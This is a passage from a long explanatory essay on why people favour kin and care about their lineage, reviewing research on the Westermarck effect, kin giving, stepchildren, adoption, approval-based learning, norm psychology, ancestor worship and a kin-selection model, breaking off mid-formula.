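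Until the mid-twentieth century, many families in northern Taiwan took in a baby girl and raised her to marry their son, a practice anthropologists call minor marriage. Her future mother-in-law often nursed her. In a major marriage, the couple usually first met on their wedding day. In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, Arthur Wolf describes reconstructing more than 20,000 marriages from the Japanese colonial government's household registers.

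Brides who had joined the household at an early age had 40 per cent fewer children than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also interviewed relatives and neighbours about the extramarital affairs of 551 women. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had an affair.

Fertility also depended on the girl's age when she joined the family. Women who had arrived before their first birthday had 185 births per thousand years of marriage. The rate was 229 for those who arrived at three and 266 for those who arrived at nine, with little clear change after that. The husband's age at her arrival hardly mattered unless he was at least eight years older. In the few marriages where the girl had arrived before the boy was born, fertility was almost as low as when she had arrived as an infant. The important factor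 was therefore the younger partner's age when they met.

This puzzled Wolf. He thought a wife in traditional China had too little power to frustrate her husband's desires on her own, so the husband must have felt the aversion too. But if he did, his age when they first met should have made a difference, and it didn't. The two cues Lieberman and colleagues propose could explain this. A boy of two or six who saw his mother nursing the girl would have had the stronger cue, while the girl would have had the other, many years of living with him.

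*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) discusses several other explanations for the failure of minor marriages. Families often treated these girls harshly and favoured their sons, so a girl might resent her future husband, and neighbours ridiculed such marriages. Ridicule doesn't easily explain why the girl's age on arrival mattered, but harsh treatment might, because a girl who came earlier would have endured it for longer. A harder objection to answer is that the couple may have been obeying the ordinary taboo on sibling incest, since the families brought them up as brother and sister and told them otherwise only around the time of the wedding. Minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, so growing up together reduced attraction but did not eliminate it.

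The second test comes from the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farming communities. Until about the 1980s, most of them raised children from birth in same-age groups that ate, bathed and slept in a communal children's house. The children saw their parents for two to four hours each afternoon. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among adults raised this way and found only 14 between members of the same group, though he had expected roughly 110, or about 4 per cent. None of the 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher attributed the shortfall to an aversion formed in early childhood, and claimed that parents would have welcomed such marriages.

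But marriage is a poor measure of attraction, because nearly all of these young people later served in the army, where they could meet many other possible partners. Shor cites a reanalysis by John Hartung, who calculated that marriages within groups were about as common as one would expect given the other partners available.

Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim who had lived with their group from birth until at least the age of six, and asked them directly how they had felt about its other members. A third recalled strong attraction to at least one member of the group, and another fifth recalled moderate attraction. Most of the rest had been indifferent, and only two women described anything like aversion.

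Few had acted on their attraction, and three reported consensual intercourse with someone from their group. Half of the interviewees said they had not wanted to damage the group. About a third said people around them had disapproved of such relationships, contrary to Shepher's claim. One woman who dated a former classmate in her twenties said people from kibbutzim had asked her whether the relationship was incest.

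These interviews refute the claim that growing up together generally produces disgust, but they don't rule out a weaker effect. Interviewees had on average about six peers of the opposite sex, and Shor and Simchai recorded attraction if an interviewee had been attracted to at least one of them. They didn't compare this with feelings towards outsiders. Some interviewees said they had been less attracted to group members than to other people, although about ten, mostly younger men, had noticed no difference.

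In a study published in 2012, Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel also surveyed 49 people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Shor reports that the men were less attracted to women they had lived with for longer, as Westermarck would predict, but that the women showed the opposite pattern.

Participants in the survey also rated the morality of sex between siblings and between classmates, from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). The average was 3.8 for siblings and 8.9 for classmates, although kibbutz children spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings. The label "sister" and its taboo probably explain much of the difference. Lieberman and colleagues could point out that a classmate has a different mother, so the newborn cue was missing. But an older child would seldom have seen their mother caring for a baby brother or sister either, because the baby lived in another children's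 house.

The evidence from Taiwan and the kibbutzim suggests that a shared childhood moderately reduces sexual attraction and that norms explain much of the remaining avoidance. Researchers disagree about whether the early years matter most. Wolf's data suggest that they do, and *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) found that among men without the newborn cue, those within about three years of their sister's age felt a stronger aversion to incest. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total number of years lived together mattered more, but younger siblings who started living with a brother or sister earlier had usually also lived with them for longer.

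### Who gives money to whom

We can learn little about generosity from either natural experiment. In *Evolutionary Influences on Assistance to Kin*, Cherlin (2023) tested whether help depends on genetic relatedness, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed about 5,000 American families and their descendants since 1968. From 1985 to 2019, interviewers asked people whether they had given money to help support anyone living elsewhere, and whom they had supported. Cherlin analysed up to 37,925 individuals and could follow half of them for at least eight years.

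He concentrated on siblings, nieces, nephews and cousins. Western societies have strong norms about helping parents and children, but give people more freedom with other relatives. While the survey followed them, about 8 per cent of people gave money to a sibling, a little over 2 per cent to a niece or nephew, and just under 1 per cent to a cousin. These figures include gifts by a spouse or partner. Most people have more cousins than nieces and nephews, and more nieces and nephews than siblings, so if giving simply followed the number of relatives, the order would be reversed. Siblings also came first and cousins last among Black, Hispanic and white respondents, and among women who headed their own households.

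Some of the results do not follow relatedness. About a third of people with children gave money to a child living elsewhere, but only 18 per cent gave to a parent, although people are as closely related to their parents as to their children. This difference could still fit Hamilton's rule, because the benefit, b, may be larger for a young adult, who can still have children, than for an elderly parent, who usually can't. Black respondents gave more often than others to all three kinds of relative, which Cherlin attributes to social and cultural influences. He also expected help to siblings, nieces and nephews, and cousins to approximate a ratio of 4:2:1, but siblings received more than this. However, Hamilton's rule specifies when selection favours an act of help, and it doesn't imply that the amount should be proportional to relatedness.

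The survey's categories combined full siblings with half- and step-siblings and included in-laws, so Cherlin could not test whether people favour a full sibling over a stepbrother they grew up with. The survey also did not record the size of the gifts or practical help such as childcare.

Cherlin considers the gap in help between nieces or nephews and cousins the best evidence for an evolutionary influence, because he could find no explanation for it in social science. But there are simple possible explanations. A niece is the child of someone the giver probably grew up with, and money for her also helps that sibling. She is also usually younger and poorer than the giver, while a cousin is likely to be about the same age. The direct genetic account predicts this order of help, but kin cues, affection for a sibling or family norms could each produce it in people with no inherited sense of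 how closely a niece is related to them.

### Stepchildren

A stepfather usually meets a child after infancy and knows the child isn't his. If parental feeling depends on early contact or on believing the child is one's own, he should on average feel less of it. The Canadian psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson looked for signs of this in abuse records. In *Child Abuse and Other Risks of Not Living with Both Parents* (1985), they estimated that pre-school children in Hamilton, Ontario, who lived with a parent and a step-parent were 40 times as likely to become abuse cases as those who lived with both natural parents. They later reported that stepfathers killed young children at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers, though such killings are very rare even among stepfathers.

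Hans Temrin and colleagues examined child homicides in Sweden between 1975 and 1995 and, in *Step-parents and Infanticide* (2000), found no excess risk from step-parents. Daly and Wilson replied that the comparison had not properly accounted for the children's ages. Infants and toddlers are at the greatest risk of being killed by a parent, but few have a step-parent, because parents need time to separate and find new partners. When Daly and Wilson compared young children of the same age, the Swedish risk was several times higher for those in the care of a step-parent. In 2011 Temrin and other colleagues argued that adults with a history of violence or crime are more common in stepfamilies, which could raise the risk there whether or not the adult is the child's genetic parent.

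The estimated effect in Britain also shrank on re-examination. In *Child Homicides by Stepfathers* (2019), Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson estimated the risk to young stepchildren at about 16 times that to genetic children. This fell to about six times when they accounted for the fact that stepfathers tend to be younger, and they found no extra risk above the age of four. A sixfold difference is still large, but this kind of comparison cannot show that the lack of a genetic tie caused it.

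Cherlin cites studies in which step-parents and stepchildren gave each other less help than biological parents and children did. This has more than one explanation. A stepfather has spent fewer years with the child, and the child may have another father who is expected to pay. The stepfather may also have chosen his partner without wanting her child.

Adoptive parents help to separate these explanations because, like stepparents, they are usually unrelated to the child, but they have gone to great trouble to get one. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues reported their result in the title of their Dutch study, *Elevated Risk of Child Maltreatment in Families with Stepparents but Not with Adoptive Parents* (2009). Being unrelated to a child therefore does not by itself lead to mistreatment. But agencies screen adoptive parents, so the study doesn't show how an average adult would treat a stranger's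 child.

### Adoption, by relatives and by strangers

In many Pacific island societies, adoption has long been common, and parents may give up a child even when they could raise it themselves. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins cited such customs as evidence against sociobiology in *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976). He argued that people organise kinship by cultural rules, which often place them in a household or descent group with distant relatives and separate them from close ones. In *What Kinship Is—And Is Not* (2013), he described kin as people who belong to one another and take part in each other's lives. On this view, birth is only one way of becoming kin, and feeding or raising a child can be another.

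Joan Silk tested the biological alternative in *Adoption and Kinship in Oceania* (1980). She examined records from eleven Pacific societies and found that most adoptive parents were close relatives of the child, such as grandparents, aunts and uncles. This fits Hamilton's rule, since the adults were largely raising children who shared their genes. It does not refute Sahlins, because a norm that grandparents may claim a grandchild would produce the same records. To distinguish the two views, one would need to see whom people help when their society's rules count a distant genetic relative as closer than a near one. Sahlins's argument also has a gap, because cultural rules can determine who belongs to a household without determining how fond its members are of one another.

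In the Taiwanese marriages, a woman who had a son and then a daughter would commonly give the daughter away and raise another family's girl for her son to marry. Wealthy families gave away daughters at the same rate as poor ones, Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion* reports, so poverty does not explain the practice. Wolf concluded that mothers gave up their daughters, sometimes after raising them for months or years, for the sake of the household's future and their own status. Custom and advantage could therefore outweigh any attachment a mother had formed while caring for her daughter.

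Today many people adopt children unrelated to them. In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), Hamilton, Cheng and Powell compared American families with children in the first year of school. Couples who had adopted invested at least as much money, time and attention in their children as couples raising their biological children. The adoptive couples tended to be older and richer, which explained part of their advantage.

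The direct genetic account can explain devotion to an adopted baby more easily than the decision to adopt, because people make that decision before there is a baby to respond to. Social reinforcement could explain the decision, since many communities admire people who adopt, but so could a wish for a child, whether genetically related or not. Adopting an adult to carry on a family is a different case, because the adopters want an heir and are not taking on a child to raise.

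### An inherited rule with a learned object

Favouring kin could be both innate and learned, so asking which it is doesn't help much. If people inherit a disposition to treat as a sibling any baby their mother nurses and any child they live with for years, the disposition is innate, but experience determines whom it applies to. A Taiwanese boy whose parents gave away his sister and brought in a girl to be his future bride would have learned to regard the wrong girl as his sister, through a rule that worked in most families.

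The evidence for such a rule is fairly good for sexual aversion but weaker for generosity, where people's beliefs about who is related to them matter at least as much as the years they spent together. People get these beliefs largely from others, and norms attach duties and prohibitions to them. Social reinforcement and cultural selection therefore help explain why people favour kin, even if the direct genetic account is right about the cues. The combined account would have to add inherited kin cues to its general rewards, at least for relatives who grow up together.

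These inherited cues apply only to people who have met. A woman who has never met her cousin abroad did not grow up with him or see him as a newborn. If she would still lend him money, that is probably because her family taught her that cousins count as kin. People can likewise know of their great-great-grandparents only from what others have told them.

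## How approval can make people value something new

A boy can learn his great-great-grandfather's name without caring about it. The combined account needs a process by which other people's approval makes him care about it himself, even when nobody is there to approve. Rigoli and Lennon describe two processes that might do this. In conditioned reinforcement, people or animals start to want a neutral thing because it has regularly come before something good. In imitative incentive learning, a person works out what others want and starts to want it too.

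### From signal to goal

*Acquisition of Instrumental Conditioned Reinforcement Is Resistant to the Devaluation of the Unconditioned Stimulus* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment on conditioned reinforcement in rats. As Rigoli and Lennon describe it, the rats repeatedly saw a cue before they received sugar water, until the cue alone made them salivate. The researchers then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them ill and put them off the sugar. Finally, the rats were given a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, and they pressed it again and again.

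If the rats had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar, they should have lost interest in pressing the lever once sugar made them feel sick. They kept pressing, so they apparently wanted the cue for itself. A human equivalent would be a man who first wanted an heir because it would please his neighbours and still wanted one after he came to despise them.

Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this kind of learning evolved because it saves thought. Someone who wants a good name for its own sake doesn't have to work out, at every choice, how it will lead to help at harvest time. But such a desire can outlast its usefulness, as it did in the rats.

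Children can learn this way by watching. In *Vicarious Conditioned Reinforcement in Children* (1976), Arenson had one group of children perform an action, see a visual cue and then receive a reward. A second group only watched other children do this, and a control group saw neither cue nor reward. Later, children in the first two groups were more likely than the control group to do something that produced the cue, even though no reward followed.

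Rigoli and Lennon apply the idea to medieval French serfs. A serf whose lord punished him for disobedience, or who saw the lord punish others, might have come to value obedience for its own sake. This example is hypothetical, and they cite no experiment in which approval created a desire as strong as the desire for an heir. The experiments show that such learning happens, but not that it can produce a concern that lasts for decades.

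### Wanting what other people want

In *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement From Observation*, Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) tested something closer to imitation. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct response, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children did to earn them. The next time the first group worked for discs, their performance improved.

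Rigoli and Lennon interpret the result as showing that the children assumed their peers wanted the discs and began to want them too. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the rats, because the experiment had no step like the illness. The children may have wanted the discs only as a means, because they concluded that the discs were good for something or that an adult would be pleased to see them collect some.

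The same uncertainty applies to copying outside the laboratory. Someone who copies a celebrity's haircut may like the haircut or may only want to be popular. Rigoli and Lennon say researchers don't yet know when copying changes what people want for its own sake.

People prefer to copy those who resemble them, who are skilled or have high status, and, especially in childhood, who mean to teach. Whom people see as similar depends partly on what their society believes. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that French serfs probably copied other serfs more than they copied nobles, because people thought of the social orders as different by birth. If so, a noble family's preoccupation with its lineage would have had little influence on the serfs who worked its land, and would have spread more easily once ordinary people saw the rich as people like themselves.

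### Ten occasions with approval and ten without

A simple rule from learning theory shows how approval could build up a value and how its absence could wear it down:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is how much a person values having an heir, and r is the reward on a given occasion. The learning rate α sets how far V moves towards r each time.

Suppose a boy doesn't care about having heirs, so V = 0, and adults show approval worth r = 1 whenever he talks about having a family one day. With α = 0.2, each occasion closes a fifth of the gap between V and r. The first raises V to 0.2. The second closes a fifth of the remaining 0.8, which raises V by 0.16 to 0.36. After n occasions V is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.89 after ten.

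He then moves to a place where nobody reacts when he mentions heirs. Because r is now 0, V loses a fifth of its size each time he mentions them, falling from 0.89 to about 0.10 after ten mentions. The table compares this with three other possibilities that also start from 0.89.

| The next ten occasions | V afterwards |
|---|---|
| No approval | 0.10 |
| No approval from others, but he imagines approval worth 0.3 | 0.36 |
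| Half as much approval as before | 0.54 |
| No approval, but he now learns a tenth as fast (α = 0.02) | 0.73 |

The rule fits the rats' behaviour. Making the sugar unpleasant changed the sugar's value but not V, which belongs to the cue and changes only when the cue appears again. The rule also implies that the rats would eventually have stopped pressing, since the cue no longer led to anything good. An acquired incentive can therefore persist for a while after its original reward is lost, but it needs some other support to last.

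The value falls each time expected approval doesn't come, and time alone has no effect. A man who never thinks about heirs keeps his V of 0.89 for thirty years, while one who raises the subject every week and gets no response loses most of it within three months. Real people also forget, which the rule doesn't include.

The combined account predicts that a change in approval will affect young people faster than older people. The rule alone doesn't predict this, because with the same α a 70-year-old would lose the value as quickly as a 20-year-old. For the young to change faster, either people must learn more slowly about such things as they age, as in the last row of the table, or older people must have other sources of support for what they value.

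### What could keep the wish alive

Imitation is one way a man's wish for heirs can last after approval has stopped, if most people around him still want heirs. Rigoli and Lennon think that some rituals and taboos survive this way long after they stop bringing any reward, especially if they take little money or effort. Imitation should therefore preserve the custom of naming a child after a grandfather more easily than the custom of having six children, who take far more money and effort to raise.

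Rigoli and Lennon also count tales, myths and rumours among the ways people learn from rewards and punishments that others receive. Each time villagers retell how a spendthrift lost his family's fields and died alone, listeners connect losing land with misery. A few people's losses could in this way influence hundreds of people who never lost any land.

Byrnes, who proposed approval reward, argues that imagining a friend's or an idol's admiration also brings a faint version of the pleasure of receiving it. He thinks most people do this thousands of times a day, usually without noticing, and that it accounts for much of what we call pride. It would also affect which wishes people regard as truly their own. Someone whose friends admire readers will tend to see reading as what he really wants and his restlessness as a weakness. If his friends admired hikers instead, he might think the opposite.

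People can imagine the approval of someone who is dead. Byrnes allows that historical figures, and even characters in films, can serve as idols. A farmer whose late father begged him to keep the land can picture his father's satisfaction for the rest of his own life, and his father can no longer change his mind. If imagined approval works as Byrnes believes, the dead may be an especially stable source of it, and they are also the people most often associated with a family's past.

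### Outcomes after death

Nobody experiences what happens after their death. A man who leaves his land to his grandchildren will never find out whether they kept it, so that outcome can never reward him. If he learned to care about it, he learned from experiences during his life, such as praise for his plans, the pleasure of imagining them, or hearing how people around him spoke of the dead.

He may care about more than these present pleasures. In the model of decision-making that Rigoli and Lennon use, a person assigns values to imagined outcomes, including ones far in the future that the person won't be there to see. If years of approval have made him value the idea of his family on the land, he can value their being there in 2150 and choose accordingly.

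Reinforcement could also leave him wanting only the comforting thought that his family will keep the land. He might have to choose between two futures. In one, his family keeps the land, but he dies believing they have sold it. In the other, they sell it, but he dies believing they have kept it. He would choose the first if he cared about his lineage and the second if he wanted only comfort. We can't predict his choice from the approval he has received, because talking about heirs, thinking about them and providing for them earned approval together throughout his life.

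This lack of feedback makes concern about lineage unusual. A cook can test a recipe by eating the food, but a man who overestimates the benefit of keeping the family land together may never discover his mistake. His opinion therefore depends heavily on what other people say, and we should expect opinions about lineage to differ more between societies than opinions about food.

The direct genetic account has a similar problem, because an unborn descendant has no smell or cry to trigger an inherited reward. Selection, however, can depend on what happens after a person dies. If families that provided for their heirs lasted longer, their customs did too. Selection among families and groups can therefore shape what earns approval in ways that one person's experience could not.

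### Approval as a teacher

Learning from approval has some advantages over learning from results. A child learns more safely from a scolding than from eating a poisonous mushroom. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can object to his technique while he is still sowing. The wait for results is even longer with heirs, because many of the practical drawbacks of childlessness, if there are any, appear in old age, when it is too late to learn from them.

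Learning from approval works only if the people approving are well informed and want the learner to do well. In a small band that hunts together, everyone can see who takes too much meat, and parents have good reason to teach their children to share before others punish them for greed. The learner's interests and those of the people approving are less closely aligned over births. Parents who want grandchildren, or elders who want more workers, may praise a couple for having a child even if it leaves them worse off.

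Approval can also keep a practice going when its results are hard to judge. In a community that consults omens before planting, believers can blame a bad harvest on a mistake in the ritual, while anyone who ignores the omens looks reckless. Similarly, where everyone pities the childless, few people choose not to have children, so others have few contented childless people to learn from.

### Where the liking for approval comes from

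All of this assumes that people like approval. Byrnes thinks this liking is innate and that its strength depends on who is approving. Thirteen-year-olds copy the tastes of seventeen-year-olds because they admire them, and ignore the tastes of forty-year-olds, whom they don't admire. He sees the desire for status as one result of approval reward, although others claim that evolution made people want status for its own sake.

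Byrnes argues that selection would make approval rewarding in itself, and not only as a means of getting allies, because people, and above all children, are poor planners. He compares approval to pain. People who cannot feel pain are often careless with their bodies even when they know the dangers, and a child who had to calculate the long-term benefits of a good reputation would probably neglect it too.

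This is a good reason to think that wanting approval for its own sake is useful, but it doesn't show that people inherit the desire. Babies might acquire it through conditioned reinforcement. A contented parent tends to bring food, warmth and touch, while an angry one brings loud noise, so a baby could learn to value signs of a parent's pleasure. Rigoli and Lennon also cite a study of young children by Greer, Singer-Dudek and colleagues (2008), *The Emergence of Praise as Conditioned Reinforcement as a Function of Observation*. The title suggests that praise did not motivate some children until they had watched others. If people learn to like approval, the combined account doesn't need approval to be innately rewarding, though it still needs food, warmth and touch to be.

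Byrnes places the mechanism in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But the groups of neurons he proposes are hypothetical, unlike those that researchers have linked to parental care in mice.

A different objection, from a reader of his work, is that approval reward may explain why people follow norms but not why they began to enforce them. Punishing a liar shows others that you value honesty only if they already understand that people punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for it, and the practice would never start.

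Byrnes replied that enforcement could have begun with ordinary quarrels. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, and their parents must pick one, the sisters may get angry with each other. Onlookers learn that anger reveals what a person cares about. Someone who wants to impress an admirer of honesty can then get angry at liars. The reader found this plausible if Byrnes could explain how people come to regard someone as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out the details.

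The objection matters for lineage because lineage norms need people to enforce them as well as follow them. Neighbours have to pity the bachelor and shun the cousin who sold his fields. On Byrnes's account, they do this partly to show one another that they support these norms.

### Do people inherit a psychology for norms?

Some researchers think approval and general learning are not enough. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich, for example, believe people inherit mental mechanisms specifically for norms. In their view, people learn their group's norms from its members, but norms have affected survival for so long that natural selection equipped people to detect them, follow them and punish those who break them.

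*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) traces this position to a 2006 model by Sripada and Stich. In their model, one mechanism detects a norm and infers what it requires. Another stores the norm and makes the person want to follow it for its own sake and punish violators. Sripada and Stich pointed out that norms exist in every society, matter a great deal and appear early in childhood. They added that people follow norms even when they have nothing to gain, for example by tipping at a restaurant they will never visit again.

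Heyes accepts most of these observations but doubts that they support the conclusion. Societies with similar problems may have arrived at similar solutions. Reading is also very important, but it is far too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it. Early development would be good evidence only if children understood norms before they had a chance to learn them, but adults constantly reveal what they approve of, even when they aren't trying to teach.

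She also argues that people can learn to comply for its own sake. Her example is a Victorian child who stood up whenever an adult entered the room. At first the child did it for attention and smiles. Because the feeling of standing up regularly came with these rewards, it became pleasant itself, and the child kept standing up without expecting a reward. With enough repetition, standing up could also become a habit that was hard to break. In the same way, a young couple whose relatives smile at every mention of children might come to enjoy planning a family even when they are alone.

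Other evidence suggests that people learn norms much as they learn other regularities. Children aged four to thirteen who hear that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapprove of a member who listens to another, and some explain that it isn't allowed. Adults in 30 European countries tended to consider questionable behaviour, such as paying in cash to avoid tax, more justifiable if they thought it was common. People with a mechanism designed to pick out what others approve of shouldn't so easily confuse that with what others usually do. If people do confuse the two, a child in a town where almost everyone has children might conclude, without being told, that people ought to have them.

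Brain studies provide similar evidence. When people rate faces or music and then learn that others agree with them, their reward system responds much as it does to food or money. Heyes concedes that someone who thinks norm psychology is inherited could dismiss these studies because they concern shared tastes rather than enforced rules. The findings are also compatible with an inherited mechanism that recognises norms and then uses the same reward system to motivate people.

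The evidence is mixed on whether people punish to win approval or because they inherit a taste for punishing. In laboratory games, people give up money to punish someone who cheated a third person, sometimes even when the cheat will never know. Outside the laboratory, this kind of punishment is rare when nobody is watching. Players may be trying to impress the experimenters, which would favour the approval explanation. Heyes accepts, however, that people sometimes want to punish for its own sake. She notes that rats and mice will work for the chance to fight, so the motive may not be specific to norms or to humans.

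A common objection to Heyes's theory is that if learning norms was so useful, natural selection should eventually have made the ability innate. She replies by citing research on fear, which found that snakes attract attention more readily than flowers do, probably for genetic reasons, but that people seem to learn about both in the same way once they are paying attention. She therefore expects genes to have adjusted what people notice and enjoy, including how much they enjoy social rewards, without building a special system for norms. This is compatible with an inherited liking for approval.

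The combined account could be true under either result, because both sides agree that people learn the content of norms from others. If Chudek and Henrich are right, however, people also have an inherited motive to follow whatever norms their group has, so general rewards such as approval are only part of the explanation. Neither position implies that people inherit a wish for heirs.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

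Heyes suggests several tests based on experiments in which young children correct a puppet. By age three at the latest, children who have seen an adult move an object in a particular way often protest if a puppet moves it differently. If they inherit a psychology for norms, they are defending what they take to be a rule. If they rely on general learning, they may just dislike the unfamiliar action or expect it to go unrewarded. Experimenters could first reward children for doing the opposite of what adults do. These children should then protest when the puppet copies the adult if they rely on general learning, but their behavior should change little if they inherit a psychology for norms.

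Another experiment could separate approval reward from conditioned reinforcement. Children would first learn to value a token because an older child they admire is pleased when they earn one. Later, they would see the older child bully their friends. If the token is attractive because they imagine the older child's approval, it should lose most of its appeal as soon as they stop admiring that child. If the token has acquired a value of its own, they should keep working for it until it has brought them nothing several times. The result would not be perfectly clear-cut, because Byrnes expects gut feelings to lag behind beliefs, as when someone stays nervous about a spider in a sealed box.

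Byrnes expects approval reward to be weak in people with psychopathic traits, so it would count against his explanation if they cared as much as anyone else about their family line. Finding that they cared less would be only weak evidence for it, because Heyes reports that psychopathy also impairs general learning.

The most informative people for studying lineage concern itself would be young adults who move from a community that praises heirs to one that is indifferent. Researchers could ask them repeatedly how much they want heirs, how often the subject comes up and how others react. If approval maintains the wish, the wish should weaken with the number of indifferent reactions rather than with the years since the move. It should also weaken more slowly in people who still talk regularly with relatives who praise heirs.

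## Ancestor worship and adopted heirs: lineage as an institution

Where people worship their ancestors, the subject of heirs comes up on fixed days every year, at graves and household altars, whereas relatives who praise heirs may mention it only at weddings. Family records and inheritance law often reinforce the importance of heirs. Clark and Coe, in *The interdependence of ancestors and their descendants* (2021), define ancestor worship as communicated acceptance of the claim that the dead influence their living descendants, or that the living influence the dead. "Communicated" matters because a researcher can see someone lay out food for a dead grandfather but not whether that person believes he will eat it.

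### Fathers, sons and the dead in China

In the traditional Chinese patrilineage, descent ran from father to son. World History Encyclopedia's *Ancestor Worship in Ancient China* quotes the historian R. Dawson, who describes an exchange in which the living met their ancestors' supposed physical needs and told them of births and betrothals, and the ancestors gave advice and benefits. *Changes in Perceptions of Ancestors*, a study of a village in north-eastern China in the late 1980s, reports that people also traced good and bad luck to their ancestors through *fengshui*, the art of siting graves and houses.

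Only a son could keep up the offerings. A daughter left home when she married and served her husband's ancestors, so a couple with only daughters had nobody to make offerings to them after death. This is probably one reason the Taiwanese families in Wolf's study gave away daughters.

A man without a son risked receiving no offerings after his death, and people believed that the dead who received none became hungry ghosts. The *Mencius*, a Confucian classic of about the fourth century BC, ranks having no heir as the worst of three ways to fail one's parents. Imperial Chinese law in principle allowed a husband to divorce a wife who bore no son. He could also take a concubine or adopt a boy. Families preferred to adopt a brother's son because, by tradition, the dead accepted offerings only from their own kin, though some families adopted outsiders. If a man died without an heir, his relatives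 could appoint one for him, and the boy they chose usually inherited the property. A man's brothers could therefore gain property for their own sons by insisting that every man needed an heir and that the heir should be a nephew.

Some of these customs survive. The biologists Stucky and Gardner (2023) write in *Kin selection favors religious traditions* that many Chinese families still keep a genealogy that shows members their place in the family and their duties, which include continuing the male line. In *Still under the ancestors’ shadow?*, Hu and Tian (2018) analysed a 2010 national survey and found that people who took part in ancestor worship tended to marry earlier and have more children and more sons. The rites may encourage people to have children, but parents of sons may also take more interest in the rites because they have someone to pass them on to. Another possibility is that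 conservative families favour both the rites and having more children.

Ancestor worship is far from universal. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* (Peoples et al., 2016) reports that fewer than half of the hunter-gatherer societies in its sample believed that dead kin could influence the living. The !Kung of southern Africa fear the ghosts of recently dead relatives but do not worship their ancestors. Earlier research found active ancestor worship more often in societies that trace descent through one line and leave important decisions to the kin group. Ancestor worship helps such groups keep control of property.

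If concern for lineage were genetically inherited, we might expect to find it among foragers too, though not necessarily as worship. The connection with property suggests a simpler explanation. Foragers who eat what they gather the same day have little to pass on, unlike a family with rice fields, which has something to lose if it dies out.

### A tradition that serves the ancestor

Anthropologists working in tribal societies often saw people help very distant relatives. Kathryn Coe and colleagues, in *Culture, Altruism, and Conflict Between Ancestors and Descendants* (2010), treated this as a puzzle because Hamilton's rule predicts little help even for a second cousin (r = 1/32).

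Darwin considered whether groups of altruists might outlast groups of selfish people. But as Coe and Palmer point out in *The Words of Our Ancestors*, he also saw that the less altruistic members of each group would leave more offspring. The anthropologists Craig Palmer, Lyle Steadman and Coe proposed another solution. A woman who teaches her children to recognise distant relatives, treat them like close ones and teach their own children to do the same may end up with more descendants than a woman who doesn't. Palmer and Steadman called this a "descendant-leaving strategy". They hypothesised that ancestor worship is such a tradition, since it reminds people whom they descend from and therefore who else shares that ancestor.

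The descendants may lose by it. Suppose a woman could give up having one child so that her first cousin could raise two more. The sacrifice would not serve her own genetic interests, but their shared grandmother would end up with one more great-grandchild. Coe and colleagues call this ancestor-descendant conflict. The idea extends the biologist Robert Trivers's 1974 argument that parents benefit when their children are more generous to one another than is in the children's own genetic interests.

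The ancestor who founded a tradition is usually dead, so it depends on people who have less to gain from it than she had. Suppose a great-grandmother founds a tradition of helping kin, and one of her great-granddaughters is deciding whether to help a second cousin. The great-grandmother is equally related to both women, so for her genetic interests, a benefit to the cousin counts as much as an equal cost to the helper. The benefit counts half as much as the cost for the helper's grandmother, an eighth as much for the helper's mother, and 1/32 as much for the helper herself. A mother who adjusted the teaching to suit her own genetic interests would therefore weaken it considerably.

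Coe and colleagues' argument depends on children copying the tradition faithfully even when this disadvantages them. Children learn readily from their parents, and a belief that the dead are watching could discourage changes. However, parents may not be the main teachers. Garfield and a colleague have proposed that in egalitarian societies, community leaders often teach kinship structures and origin stories. A leader might use these to keep living allies together, regardless of how the founder's descendants fare.

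### How many relatives live nearby

Coe and colleagues calculated how much help to expect between particular relatives, but not how often those relatives meet. A rule about helping cousins has no effect on a woman who lives among strangers. Stucky and Gardner therefore built a model that includes group size and migration.

In the model, a large population is divided into groups, each with n women who raise children. A mother teaches her daughters how to recognise co-descendants (women descended from the same ancestor in the female line) and how much to value them. Each daughter leaves her group with probability d when she grows up and settles far from any relative. Sons always leave. Two women in a group can therefore be co-descendants only if both stayed where they were born, which has probability (1 − d)².

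If both stayed, they have the same mother with probability 1/n. Otherwise they are co-descendants only if their mothers were. If γ is the chance that two women in one generation are co-descendants, the chance in the next generation is

γ′ = (1 − d)² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)γ]

After enough generations the chance stops changing, so γ′ = γ. Solving for γ gives

γ = (1 − d)² / [n − (n − 1)(1 − d)²]

If each group has 20 women and a tenth of daughters leave, then (1 − d)² is 0.81 and γ is 0.81 / (20 − 15.39), or about 0.176. A woman then has an average of 3.3 co-descendants among the 19 other women in her group.

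The model also needs their average relatedness, r. Relatedness starts at 1/2 for sisters and falls to a quarter with each further generation back to the shared ancestor. Let δ be the chance that two co-descendants are sisters. It equals the chance that two women both stayed and have the same mother, divided by γ, which is 0.0405 / 0.176, or about 0.23. If they are not sisters, they are a quarter as closely related as their mothers were. Therefore

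r = δ/2 + (1 − δ)r/4, which gives r = 2δ / (3 + δ)

With δ = 0.23, r is about 0.143, slightly more than for a first cousin. The woman is unrelated to the rest of her group, so her average relatedness to all 19 women is 0.176 × 0.143, or about 0.025.

### When the norm is worth following

Stucky and Gardner use a simple formula for the effect of helping. If a woman gives an amount of help x to each of s people, and her relatedness to them is ρ, her inclusive fitness changes by

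s(ρx − ½x²)

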